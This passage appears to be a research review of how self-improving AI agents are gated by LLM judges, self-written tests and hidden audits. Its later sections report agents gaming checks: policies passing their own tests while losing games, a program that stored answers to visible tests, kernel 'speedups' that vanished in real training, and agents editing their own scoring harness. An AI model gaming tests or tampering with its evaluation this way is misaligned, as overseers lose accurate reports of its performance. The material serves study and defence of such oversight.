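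Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, assume that a judge without the correct answer has to work out its own answer before it can grade another. In their model, the judge accepts answers that match its own and rejects all others. Its competence c is the probability that its own answer is right, and k is the number of possible answers. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the k − 1 wrong answers. It therefore accepts a correct answer with probability c, and accepts a given wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

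The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 1/2 for one that does no better than chance. If the judge only accepts or rejects, the AUC is half of 1 plus the difference between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. Substituting the two probabilities gives

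AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1))

The judge does better than chance only if c is greater than 1/k, the success rate of guessing. For free text, where k is effectively infinite, the formula becomes (1 + c)/2, because two independent wrong answers almost never match.

One task was a set of five-option multiple-choice questions in research mathematics. The judge, Claude Sonnet, solved 26.7% of them on its own, not much more than the 20% expected from guessing. Under the model, the judge should accept 26.7% of correct answers and 18.3% of wrong ones, which gives an AUC of 1/2 + (0.267 × 5 − 1)/(2 × 4) ≈ 0.542. The observed AUC was 0.489, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance.

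A gate adds up many such verdicts, which helps only if the judge is better than chance. Even if the judge reached the predicted 0.542, a skill that raised the agent's accuracy by 10 percentage points would raise its judged score by 0.8 points, while chance alone would move a score based on 100 answers by about 4 points.

The researchers recorded these scores during runs of SkillOpt, a program that rewrites a skill document for a fixed model. Every decision was based on an exact check against the correct answers, so the judge could not affect which candidates came next. On factual questions with free-text answers, Sonnet had a competence of 56.7%, and its AUC was 0.735 against a predicted 0.783. Chen, Wei and colleagues treat the formula as an upper limit, because noise in the scores weakens the signal and because a judge and an agent with similar training may share more mistakes than the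 formula accounts for. The limit held in four of five combinations of judge and task.

The exception was a smaller judge on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the observed value was 0.794, above the limit of 0.694. That comparison mixed answers to different questions, which can make a judge look better than it is. A judge that gives high scores on easy questions will often rank a correct answer above a wrong one, even if it ignores the answers themselves. On the factual questions, mixing raised Sonnet's AUC from 0.735 to 0.855. The researchers could not remove this effect from the GPQA result because the data contained only one answer per question.

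Developers may greatly overestimate a judge's competence if they rely on its published benchmark score. Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 84.0% on the questions it answered within its output limit, but 62.6% when unanswered questions were counted as wrong. It solved 54.7% of similar questions that it was less likely to have seen in training. For questions with four options, the formula gives an AUC of 0.89 at 84.0% accuracy and 0.70 at 54.7%.

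### When the judge controls acceptance

Chen, Wei and colleagues then ran the same optimizer with an exact check, an LLM judge or a random choice as the gate that decides which changes are kept, and held everything else fixed. They had first screened each judge on stored answers, passing it if the confidence interval for its AUC, calculated within questions, lay above 1/2.

| Task | Gate | AUC | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Final score |
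|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Exact check | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.908 |
| Factual questions | Judge that passed | 0.735 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.825 |
| Factual questions | Judge that failed | 0.620 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.842 |
| Factual questions | Random | – | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Mathematics | Exact check | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.363 |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed | 0.425 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.238 |
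| Mathematics | Random | – | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.350 |

Both judges that failed the screen accepted candidates that lowered the true score. The judge that passed accepted no such candidates, and its only errors were rejecting improvements. On mathematics, every run with the judge gate ended below every run with the random gate, and the overall gap was large. A judge whose scores are slightly negatively correlated with the true scores can systematically favor worse candidates, which a random gate does not do.

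The error rates are hard to interpret because the paper gives neither their denominators nor the number of candidates. The 0.50 on mathematics could be the share of harmful candidates that were accepted or the share of accepted candidates that were harmful. The researchers compare it with a coin flip, which suggests the first. But a random gate accepts harmful and helpful candidates equally often, so under that definition its two error rates should add up to about 1, and on mathematics they add up to 0.5. Either the rates were calculated from very few candidates or they have some other denominator.

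Each gate had only three runs on factual questions and two on mathematics, and the gates were not given the same candidates, because every accepted skill shapes the next proposal. On factual questions, the judge that passed the screen ended slightly below the one that failed it, and both ended below the random gate. On mathematics, even the exact check barely beat random choice. The experiment is some evidence that a judge that does no better than chance accepts harmful changes, but it gives no reason to expect better final results from a judge that passes the screen.

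### Rubrics and outside evidence

The solver model covers tasks with a single correct answer, where the judge can rely only on its own solution. Grading can be easier than solving when the judge has a rubric or external evidence, or when a simple check is enough, such as whether the units are right or whether one step of a proof follows. Chen, Wei and colleagues expect judges to do better than the formula predicts in those cases.

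*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a test in which language models judged, without running the code, whether a patch would pass its tests. The model had to file its findings as structured records, and an ordinary program checked each record before admitting it. The program blocked the model from accepting a patch if the records contained a failing outcome or left a required analysis open. The F1 score for identifying bad patches combines the share of rejections that were right with the share of bad patches rejected. On SWE-bench-Live, it rose from 0.256 to 0.543 for GLM-5 and from 0.032 to 0.496 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Many errors remained, partly because the program can confirm that a cited line of code exists but not that it supports the model's claim.

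Rubrics have also given useful results for skill documents. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026), a judge read only the text of each skill and scored it on five criteria, giving an excerpt and a reason for every score. Its instructions were not to reward length or fluent prose, and to cap the generality score if a skill presented literal answers or test-specific tricks as general rules. In 108 of 126 pairs of finished skills (86%), the skill with the higher score also did better in tests. The pairs reuse the same documents, so they are not 126 independent trials. They also compare finished skills, whereas a gate compares a candidate with the incumbent it came from, and those two may differ much less.

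Evidence helps only if the judge receives it and can use it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes systems that act on a judge's reports. On HaluEval, a question-answering benchmark, when the judge saw the question and the answer but not the source material, the system's score fell by 0.037 in one set of runs and by 0.073 in another. In the first set, the score fell almost as much (0.030) in a control condition, so the missing source material may not explain the loss there. Providing the source material prevented the decline with one family of judges but not with Gemini.

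### Bad skills that a lenient judge never removes

Some systems keep evaluating a change after adopting it. In Ratchet, a system by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), a fixed model writes its own skills and later retires those with poor outcomes. Ratchet also limits how many skills can be active at once. The researchers cite an evaluation in which skills written by language models gave no benefit on average over having no skills, while skills curated by people added 16.2 percentage points. They conclude that the difficulty is in managing a collection of skills, not in writing them.

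Retirement depends on noticing failures, and *The Blind Curator* (2026) examines what happens when a judge passes failures as successes. The experiment used a report-writing agent, with a check on code generation. The researchers deliberately corrupted a deterministic reward to control the size and direction of the judge's errors. Retirement kept working when successes and failures were equally likely to be misjudged. When the judge passed failures as successes, retirement stopped once the false-pass rate exceeded a sharp threshold, and no amount of further data restored it.

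An example shows how such a threshold can arise. *Beyond Gain* (2026) describes rules that retire skills based on their net success. Suppose a system removes a skill if tasks done with it fail more often than they succeed, and a bad skill succeeds 20% of the time. If the judge passes 40% of failures but never fails a success, the recorded success rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%, and the skill stays. More data would only make the system more certain of the 52%. The threshold for this skill is a false-pass rate of 37.5%, above which its recorded success rate exceeds 50%. If the judge instead misreads 40% of both successes and failures, the recorded rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 44%, and the system still removes the skill once it has enough data.

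The same problem appeared across domains and failure rates, except with graders that almost never passed a failure. It was visible only when real retirements were counted separately from skills that dropped out because the collection was full. Without separate counts, a system can appear to be cleaning up its skills when it is only making room for new ones.

The effect on the agent's work was less consistent. Quality fell only where the false passes also left the system with too little material for writing new skills. Elsewhere it held steady, so an operator who watched only the average score would not notice that retirement had stopped. *The Blind Curator* proposes an audit before deployment that injects known defects and measures whether the judge catches them, to find out which side of the threshold the judge is on.

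The scores that LLM judges give in practice can look very lenient. In *SkillCenter* (2026), a large library of skills for agents, GPT-5.2 rated 114,565 skills from 1 to 5 and gave 82.1% of them exactly 4. The gate excluded skills that scored below 3, about 3% of the total. Nobody established how many of the remaining skills were bad, so the false-pass rate is unknown, but a judge that gives most skills the same score can't help much in choosing between them.

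### A fixed judge and a changing agent

An audit before deployment measures the judge's errors on the outputs available at the time, but those errors may change as a self-improving agent changes. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, examined 35 public versions of mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent, on 250 problems from SWE-bench. Three judges (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol) read each problem and the agent's patch, without test results, and decided whether the patch solved the problem. Li compared their verdicts with the test results.

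For the median agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66% of the patches that failed the tests, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. These rates are for failed patches, not for harmful changes to an agent. They varied widely between agents, from 7.5% to 95% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the same problems, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. They also accepted correct patches from stronger agents more often, but by a smaller margin, so they were worse at telling correct patches from failed ones when the agent was stronger.

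Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, on the same problems. Faulty tests could explain this if stronger agents more often wrote good patches that the tests wrongly failed. To check, Li had another model review a sample of patches alongside the official fix. This model disputed the test result for 23% of the failed patches that at least two judges had accepted, but no more often for stronger agents. Li compared different public agents, most of them built on different models, so the results do not show that a fixed judge becomes more lenient as one agent improves itself, though that would be expected if the pattern carries over.

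The errors had a modest effect on decisions about upgrades. The judges ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. Li also had each of the three judges compare 20 pairs of older and newer versions, for 60 decisions in all. In eight decisions, the judge's scores showed a clear improvement that the tests could not confirm, and in three, the judge missed an improvement that the tests did show. The measured effect was still positive in six of the eight unconfirmed cases, so most of those upgrades were probably not harmful. None of the 20 upgrades was clearly a decline, so the experiment could not measure how often judges accept a clear decline.

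Li did find a clear reversal on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. On its retail tasks, GPT-4o did 9.0 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to the final state of the database, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, scored it 17.8 points better. The likely cause is a rule in the benchmark's policy against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and the judge cited it in about a third of the cases where it rejected a successful Claude conversation. The judge was wrong about the measured outcome, but it was applying a policy rule that the official score doesn't check.

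Li tested whether judges are lenient towards strong agents because those agents write convincing accounts of their work. In a randomized experiment with 21 agent configurations and 100 problems, each judge saw a patch alone, with the agent's own final message, or with a message the same agent had written about a different problem. Adding the agent's own message changed the acceptance rate for failed patches by −1.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero, and the upper limits of the confidence intervals were increases of about 1 to 3.5 points. The judges were just as lenient without the message, so it can't be the main cause of their leniency. This result applies to a closing message shown with a patch, not to full records of the agent's work or to tests the agent wrote itself.

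### Calibrating and anchoring the judge

Developers can try to reduce a judge's errors by comparing it with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that runs a judge on items scored by experts, analyses the disagreements, rewrites the judge's prompt and repeats. They can also leave the judge as it is and correct its scores for known error rates:

estimated success rate = (judged rate − false-acceptance rate) / (acceptance rate for correct outputs − false-acceptance rate)

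These error rates come from an earlier version of the agent and may not hold for the new one. Suppose the old version solves half its tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct patches and 60% of its wrong ones, or 75% overall. The new version also solves half its tasks, but its wrong patches are more convincing and the judge accepts 66% of them, which raises the overall acceptance rate to 78%. The uncorrected comparison shows a false gain of 3 points. Correcting the 78% with the old error rates gives (0.78 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60) = 60%, a false gain of 10 points.

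Li found that this happens with real agents. Correcting the newer version's judged score with the older version's error rates made the comparison less accurate in 59 of 60 cases and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The division used in the correction also magnifies random error, so accuracy would suffer somewhat even if the judge had the same error rates for every version. In simulations of such a judge, the average error grew by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

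Collecting new labels for both versions avoids the problem, but the judge's verdicts then add little. With 80 tasks labelled by running the tests, adding the judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks narrowed the confidence interval by about 5%. A common way to monitor a judge is to rescore a fixed set of labelled outputs. This can show whether the judge has changed, but not whether it misjudges the new agent's outputs.

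In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the opaque judge with a metric that people can inspect. The metric combines small detectors, each for a particular drawback in an output. A search tries combinations of detectors and favours those that agree with ten reference items and with a consensus on unlabelled outputs. The researchers then audit the result against a separate reference set that the search does not use. The audit matters because a search can find a metric that fits the original ten items by chance. Even a metric that agreed with ten new, randomly chosen items could be wrong about as many as 26% of such items (the upper 95% confidence limit).

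A more elaborate system lets judges improve along with the agents they score. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) divides the search into epochs and keeps the judge fixed within each one. During an epoch, the system develops rival judges and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current judge only if it scores higher on the anchor. The score is a cautious estimate of accuracy, a low percentile of the values that fit the results so far. At the 5th percentile, a judge that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets about 0.64 and one that is right on 80 of 100 gets about 0.73, which makes it harder for a rival to take over after a short lucky run.

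When a new judge takes over, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that replacing a judge can change the scores of unchanged outputs. Without the deletion, an agent could rank above another only because a more lenient judge had scored it.

The results are most convincing where tests checked the final agents. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks, the search used both tests and an evolving code reviewer. The best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search without the evolving reviewer. The difference was smaller on Polyglot, at 71.7% compared with 69.9%. In these experiments, the judge supplemented real tests and did not have to replace them.

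The system had no such tests for writing scientific papers. A panel of four LLM reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best evolved writer and 21.8% of those by the best writer from a search with a fixed reviewer. When the two searches used about the same resources, the evolved writer's rate was 38.8%. One of the four reviewers came from the evolving search, and no human reviewer saw the papers, so this is a gain on a proxy score. For mathematical proofs, the best evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7 points and a hand-built one averaged 4.07. Without the search's own grader on the panel, the evolved prover averaged 4.03 and the hand-built one 4.08.

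Anchoring did not remove every bias either. A reviewer from the search with fixed judges accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. To counter this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human papers at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the human decisions in the anchor, somewhat less often than the lenient reviewer did. The reward counts all of the earlier acceptances as mistakes, although nobody checked whether some of the papers deserved to be accepted.

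## Experiments in which the system writes or sees its own tests

An agent that writes its own tests can make the same mistake in the tests as in the code. Several experiments have compared the scores agents could see with results hidden from them.

### Game-playing programs that passed their own tests

Guo and colleagues, who derived the bound on decisions made from internal evidence, also ran an experiment with five Atari video games. Each agent wrote a policy, here an ordinary program that chooses every move in the game, and a set of tests for that program. The agent started with a weak policy and an initial set of tests, and could rewrite both in each of ten rounds.

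The researchers recorded a self-score and a true score. The self-score, from 0 to 1, was usually the share of the agent's own tests that the policy passed. The true score was the policy's average over 30 complete games that the agent never saw. Those games also differed slightly from what the agent could observe. For example, they sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one.

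Seven models on five games produced 35 final policies without any safeguard. These are some of them:

| Model | Game | Self-score | True score | Random play | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Seaquest | 1.00 | 0 | 68 | 42,055 |
| GPT-5.5 | Pong | 1.00 | −21 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Space Invaders | 0.95 | 0 | 148 | 1,669 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | Breakout | 1.00 | 19.1 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
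| Gemini-3-Flash | Ms. Pac-Man | 0.81 | 1,572 | 307 | 6,952 |

All 35 policies had a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 played worse than random. Six of those 15 were Pong policies that lost every point, which is only slightly worse than random play because random play loses nearly every point in Pong.

A self-score of 1.00 means only that a policy passed every test its author wrote, so it may not match the game score. The self-score hardly differed between useless and competent policies, so an acceptance rule based on it would have trouble telling them apart. In the table, the policy that scored nothing in Seaquest has a higher self-score than the policy that played Ms. Pac-Man five times as well as random.

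In some runs the agent never found a useful policy, and in others it found one but lost it in later edits. An agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a true score of 17.6 in Breakout, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. It passed close to 100% of its own tests throughout.

None of this requires an intent to cheat. Guo and colleagues point out that an agent may test on easier samples, lower a pass mark, or check local details that have little to do with success in the game. The policy and the tests may also rest on the same wrong assumption. For example, an agent might assume that the ball in Breakout will land directly below its current position. It might then write a policy that moves the paddle there, and a test that places the ball in 20 positions and checks that the paddle moves to the point below. The policy would pass all 20 checks but miss in the game, because the ball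 travels diagonally. Another 20 checks of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

An agent can also lose a good policy unintentionally when it replaces one strategy with another. Some of the old tests no longer apply, so the agent rewrites them to fit the new code. The new tests check whether the new strategy works as designed, but not whether it plays as well as the old one. Weaker models tended to lose good strategies this way. Stronger models kept them more often, but their test results still didn't match how the policies did in the hidden games.

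### A hidden audit outside the agent's control

Guo and colleagues' remedy, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), leaves the agent its tests but no longer lets them decide what to keep. A separate program runs an audit on game episodes that the agent has not seen and that do not overlap with the final evaluation. The audit uses the game's own scoring, with no language model or human judge. One round runs as follows:

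1. The agent submits a new policy and new tests, and the system checks that they run.
2. The system records the agent's self-score, which has no effect on the decision.
3. The audit scores the incumbent policy, giving b, and the candidate, giving c.
4. The system calculates an allowance for small losses, called the slack: δ = max(δ_min, ρ × |b|).
5. If c ≥ b − δ, the candidate policy and its tests replace the incumbent ones. Otherwise the system restores both the old policy and the old tests.
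6. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its submission.

Suppose, for example, that ρ = 0.1 and δ_min = 0.5. An incumbent with an audit score of 14 then gets a slack of 1.4, so the system accepts a candidate that scores 13 and rejects one that scores 12. The rule blocks clear losses but does not require improvement, so the agent can keep experimenting with changes that make little difference.

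In terms of the total variation bound, the audit provides evidence missing from the agent's own tests. Because the audit is secret, the agent cannot fit its policy to the audited episodes. The audit returns only a single accept-or-reject answer, so the agent gets no new score to optimise.

The researchers compared SEAL with several alternatives on Breakout. In one, the agent could change its tests only by making them stricter. In another, a gate used the agent's own tests to decide and restored the earlier policy and tests after a rejection. A version of SEAL with "open scores" told the agent the audit scores. The table gives the mean true score after ten rounds, with half the distance between the best and worst of three runs:

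| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Self-test gate | SEAL | SEAL, open scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
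| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

Stricter tests did not help. For four of the six models, they gave a lower mean than no protection, as did requiring each candidate to beat a trivial baseline. Neither condition compares the candidate with the policy it would replace. An agent can make its tests stricter while they still measure the wrong thing, and almost any policy beats a trivial one.

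SEAL had a higher mean than no protection for all six models, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 64 if it had no effect. The size of the benefit is much less certain. The reported ranges imply that at least one unprotected run beat at least one SEAL run for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Doubao. Gemini is the only model for which the ranges establish that every SEAL run beat every unprotected run.

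Revealing the audit scores lowered the mean for five models and raised it for none. Most of these differences are small compared with the spread. The largest, a drop from 35.1 to 12.7 for Doubao, involves the most variable cell in the table.

The methods in this comparison did not all get the same number of proposals, so Guo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on four models in which they did. The average true score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with the self-test gate and 15.4 with SEAL. Without protection, the final policy was on average 6.9 points below the best one found during the run. The gap was 0.5 points with the self-test gate and 0.4 with SEAL.

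This result weakens the case for an external audit. Most of the gain came from rejecting changes and returning to the earlier state, which the self-test gate also did. The hidden audit added 1.5 points on average, and for DeepSeek the self-test gate did slightly better. The researchers call this comparison a pilot and do not report how much the results varied. The two experiments give good evidence that an unprotected loop loses policies it has already found, but weaker evidence that self-written tests don't help prevent this.

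On three other games, SEAL had a higher true score than no protection in nine of 12 combinations of model and game, tied in two and was lower in one. It raised GPT-5.5's mean score in Space Invaders from 272 to 640, and DeepSeek's in Ms. Pac-Man from 204 to 1,092. Both ties were in Pong, where DeepSeek and MiniMax lost every point with or without SEAL, so the gate had no good policy to preserve.

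### Slow decline and a worn-out audit

Repeated use of the slack could allow a slow decline. Every accepted candidate becomes the new incumbent, so accepting one with a lower score lowers the standard for the next. With the 10% slack in the example, ten accepted changes that each used the whole allowance would reduce a score of 14 to 4.9, although none would look like a clear loss. Guo and colleagues do not address this directly, and say only that SEAL reduces large losses and does not guarantee steady improvement.

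Their results show no sign of such a decline, since the average loss from the best policy was only 0.4 points, but ten rounds is a short run. A designer could limit the total loss by comparing each candidate with the best version so far as well as with the incumbent. The best version's score may be partly luck, so the system would have to audit that version again periodically.

A system may also overfit an audit that it reuses, even a hidden one. Guo and colleagues rely on secrecy and the one-bit answer to prevent this. Ten accept-or-reject answers can form at most 1,024 sequences, so an agent learns little about the audit in ten rounds. But secrecy doesn't stop the gate from selecting policies that happen to suit the particular episodes in the audit, which would occur even if the agent proposed changes at random.

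A longer run with DeepSeek may be an example. SEAL accepted two early candidates and then rejected all 19 that followed. The second accepted candidate raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. As far as the hidden games could show, this change was harmful, and its higher audit score made it harder for a better policy to replace it. The run ended at 13.8, not far above the unprotected run's 12.2. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the audit is itself a proxy based on a finite sample.

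Lu's proposed method would address both objections, because its limit on errors covers the whole run and its fresh tests keep the gate from favouring policies that suit old episodes. Fresh tests are easy to produce in a video game, where a new random seed gives a new episode, but much harder when a person must write each task and check its solution.

### Tests that somebody else wrote

An agent can also fit its work to tests written by other people, if it can see the tests or their results. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests for each task check one feature at a time. The hidden tests check the same features in combination, without adding requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both. All the leading agents in the study scored nearly perfectly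 on the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely.

In one run, the task was to write a compiler for the C programming language, and the acceptance rule was to keep whichever version did best on the visible tests. One version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure replaced it with a useless program that merely stored the answers to the visible tests. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

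Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts did not work together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones for this reason.

A gap between visible and hidden test scores can arise even when humans supervise the work continuously. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under such supervision, with a large established test suite to guide development. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The suite used during development contained only valid programs, so neither the model nor its supervisors had any sign that the compiler was accepting invalid ones.

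Expanding the visible set with tests that combine features reduced the difference between visible and hidden pass rates from 35 to 9 percentage points on a database task but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler.

### Faster in isolation, no faster in use

An appendix to *SpecBench* reports an earlier study that is more relevant to accepting changes. Three models improved existing code step by step while a search procedure selected versions by a public score. The researchers then ran a private evaluation of the result and called it reward hacking if the public score had improved but the private one had not.

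The first benchmark, KernelBench, contained 43 tasks in which the agent had to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The public score was the speed of the kernel in isolation, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The second benchmark was ten problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing, with a few public test cases and a larger set of private ones.

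On KernelBench, 73.8% of optimizations raised the public score but not the private one, compared with 46.8% on ALE-Bench. These are percentages of all optimizations, not only those that raised the public score. They include runs in which the agent had to review its own work for reward hacking. In runs without that review, the rates were 78.5% on KernelBench and 44.1% on ALE-Bench.

These rates are closer to rates of false adoption than to rates of harmful change, because a result that leaves the private score unchanged counts as reward hacking. Some of the KernelBench cases may have been real improvements too small to detect. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time and becomes 1.5 times as fast, training time falls by only 0.7%, which ordinary variation in timing can hide. Other cases were clearly worse than neutral, since the definition also covers kernels that failed in the private evaluation.

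Longer searches widened the gap. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents found most of the genuine improvements early and in later steps increasingly selected code that only looked faster.

The self-review had no reliable benefit. Asking the model to review its history with a probability of 15% after each step reduced the KernelBench rate from 78.5% to 61.5%, but probabilities of 10% and 20% left it slightly higher than before. There is no obvious mechanism that would work only at 15%, so part of the reduction may be chance. A review after every significant gain in the public score reduced the rate to 59.1% on KernelBench but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. The review added no tests, so the model had to detect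 the problem from much the same evidence that had misled the search.

### Selecting agents on a score they cannot see

Later work from the same company, Weco AI, had a more encouraging result. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a set of tasks and sees only a public score on each. When its budget runs out, it submits one solution per task, and the system grades the agent by the average score of these solutions on private data. In the outer loop, a second agent proposes a change to the first agent's code, and the system keeps the change only if the new version gets a higher grade than the current one.

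This separation changes which versions the outer loop keeps. Suppose one version of the research agent scores 0.90 on the public tests by exploiting their quirks, but its solutions score 0.60 on the private data. Another version scores 0.80 on both. A rule based on public scores would keep the first, but AIDE² keeps the second. The inner agent also gets no feedback from the private data, so it can't fit its solutions to that data. But the outer agent does see the private scores, so over many rounds it could still overfit to the tasks that produce them.

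The main run lasted eight days and accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also beat the starting agent on four benchmarks not used for selection, so overfitting to the selection tasks doesn't explain the whole gain.

Across three runs of the system, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had a higher public score than the incumbent, so a gate that used only the public score, without the private grade, would have accepted them. This figure is a share of rejected candidates, not a harmful acceptance rate, and some of the rewrites fell short of the incumbent by less than the normal variation between runs.

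Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to be trained with it. The selection tasks had not included kernel work. They counted a combination as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast as the original when tested alone, but either crashed or lost more than half of that speedup in real training. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% for the version accepted at step 47 and 32% for the final version, accepted at step 85. The agent built by engineers had a rate of 39%.

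These percentages are 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 combinations. If the combinations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop from the first version to the last would be about 2 to 45 percentage points. They are not fully independent, because the same kernel can appear with several models, and all the versions come from a single run. The final agent's advantage over the engineers' agent is three combinations, too few to show a real difference. These rates cannot be compared with the 73.8% in *SpecBench*, because that study used a different definition, different models and 100 search steps instead of 20.

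The study does not identify what caused the decline. The seven accepted rewrites changed how the agent searches, what it keeps in its prompts and how it handles errors, and nobody removed these changes one at a time to see which of them mattered. Three additions seem relevant at first sight:

- Every prompt for writing code now includes a reminder that private data will decide the score and that the model should prefer solutions that generalise.
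- A selection rule now penalises solutions whose scores are far from those of the other top candidates. When the researchers replayed it on held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.
- A small patch repairs a scoring script for one of the selection tasks, which used to crash on every test case if a single one failed.

The reminder is the most obvious explanation for the lower rate, but the evidence doesn't rule out others. The rate could also have fallen because the later agents produced fewer kernels that looked faster in isolation, since only those can count as reward hacking. The private grade probably helped too, because it favoured agents whose solutions held up on unseen data, although it did not measure reward hacking on kernels.

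### Changes to the evaluation itself

The patch fixed a real fault in the scoring script, but it also meant that the agent's code could affect how the system calculated the agent's own private score. Part of the rise in that score may have come from the repair, and a harmful edit might have inflated the score in the same way. Hiding the test data does not protect an evaluation if a candidate can change the code that runs it.

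Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for such edits in the public records of five systems. They define harness tampering as a change that makes results look better without improving the agent, or that breaks a rule about matters such as access or record-keeping. The change may affect how the system runs, scores or selects a candidate, records the result, or passes information to the next round. It counts as tampering whether or not the model intended it.

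The researchers used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, as the auditor. They first tested it by planting pairs of edits in real records, one harmful and one harmless, at the same place and with the same apparent purpose. The auditor found 74.9% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. It then examined the real changes, round by round:

| System | What it changes | Rounds with at least one finding |
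|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Agent designs | 84.6% |
| Hyperagents | Agents and the component that modifies them | 73.6% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's own code | 63.1% |
| ScientistOne | Research workspaces, not its own harness | 29.6% |
| AFlow | Workflows of model calls | 18.3% |

These figures don't reliably measure how often tampering occurred, because one round may contain many edits and the auditor can wrongly flag any of them. If a round had ten harmless edits and the auditor wrongly flagged each with a probability of 6.3%, it would report at least one finding in 48% of such rounds. Its error rate on ordinary edits may be lower, because the harmless edits planted to test it closely imitated tampering. The auditor also missed a quarter of the harmful edits it was tested on. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of its findings by hand, but most were judged only by a model.

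The audit also traced the ancestry of the final best agent in each run. These agents carried an average of 5.2 findings in Hyperagents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some of these findings appeared in the first ten rounds and remained until the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 rounds.

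## Experiments with noisy benchmark scores and statistical acceptance rules

An acceptance rule can make wrong decisions when a benchmark has too few tasks, even if the benchmark measures the right thing and the system cannot change its tasks or scoring code. Because running an agent is expensive, many loops compare candidates on a few dozen tasks and reuse the same ones in every round. Several researchers have replaced the greedy rule with rules that require statistical evidence of an improvement.

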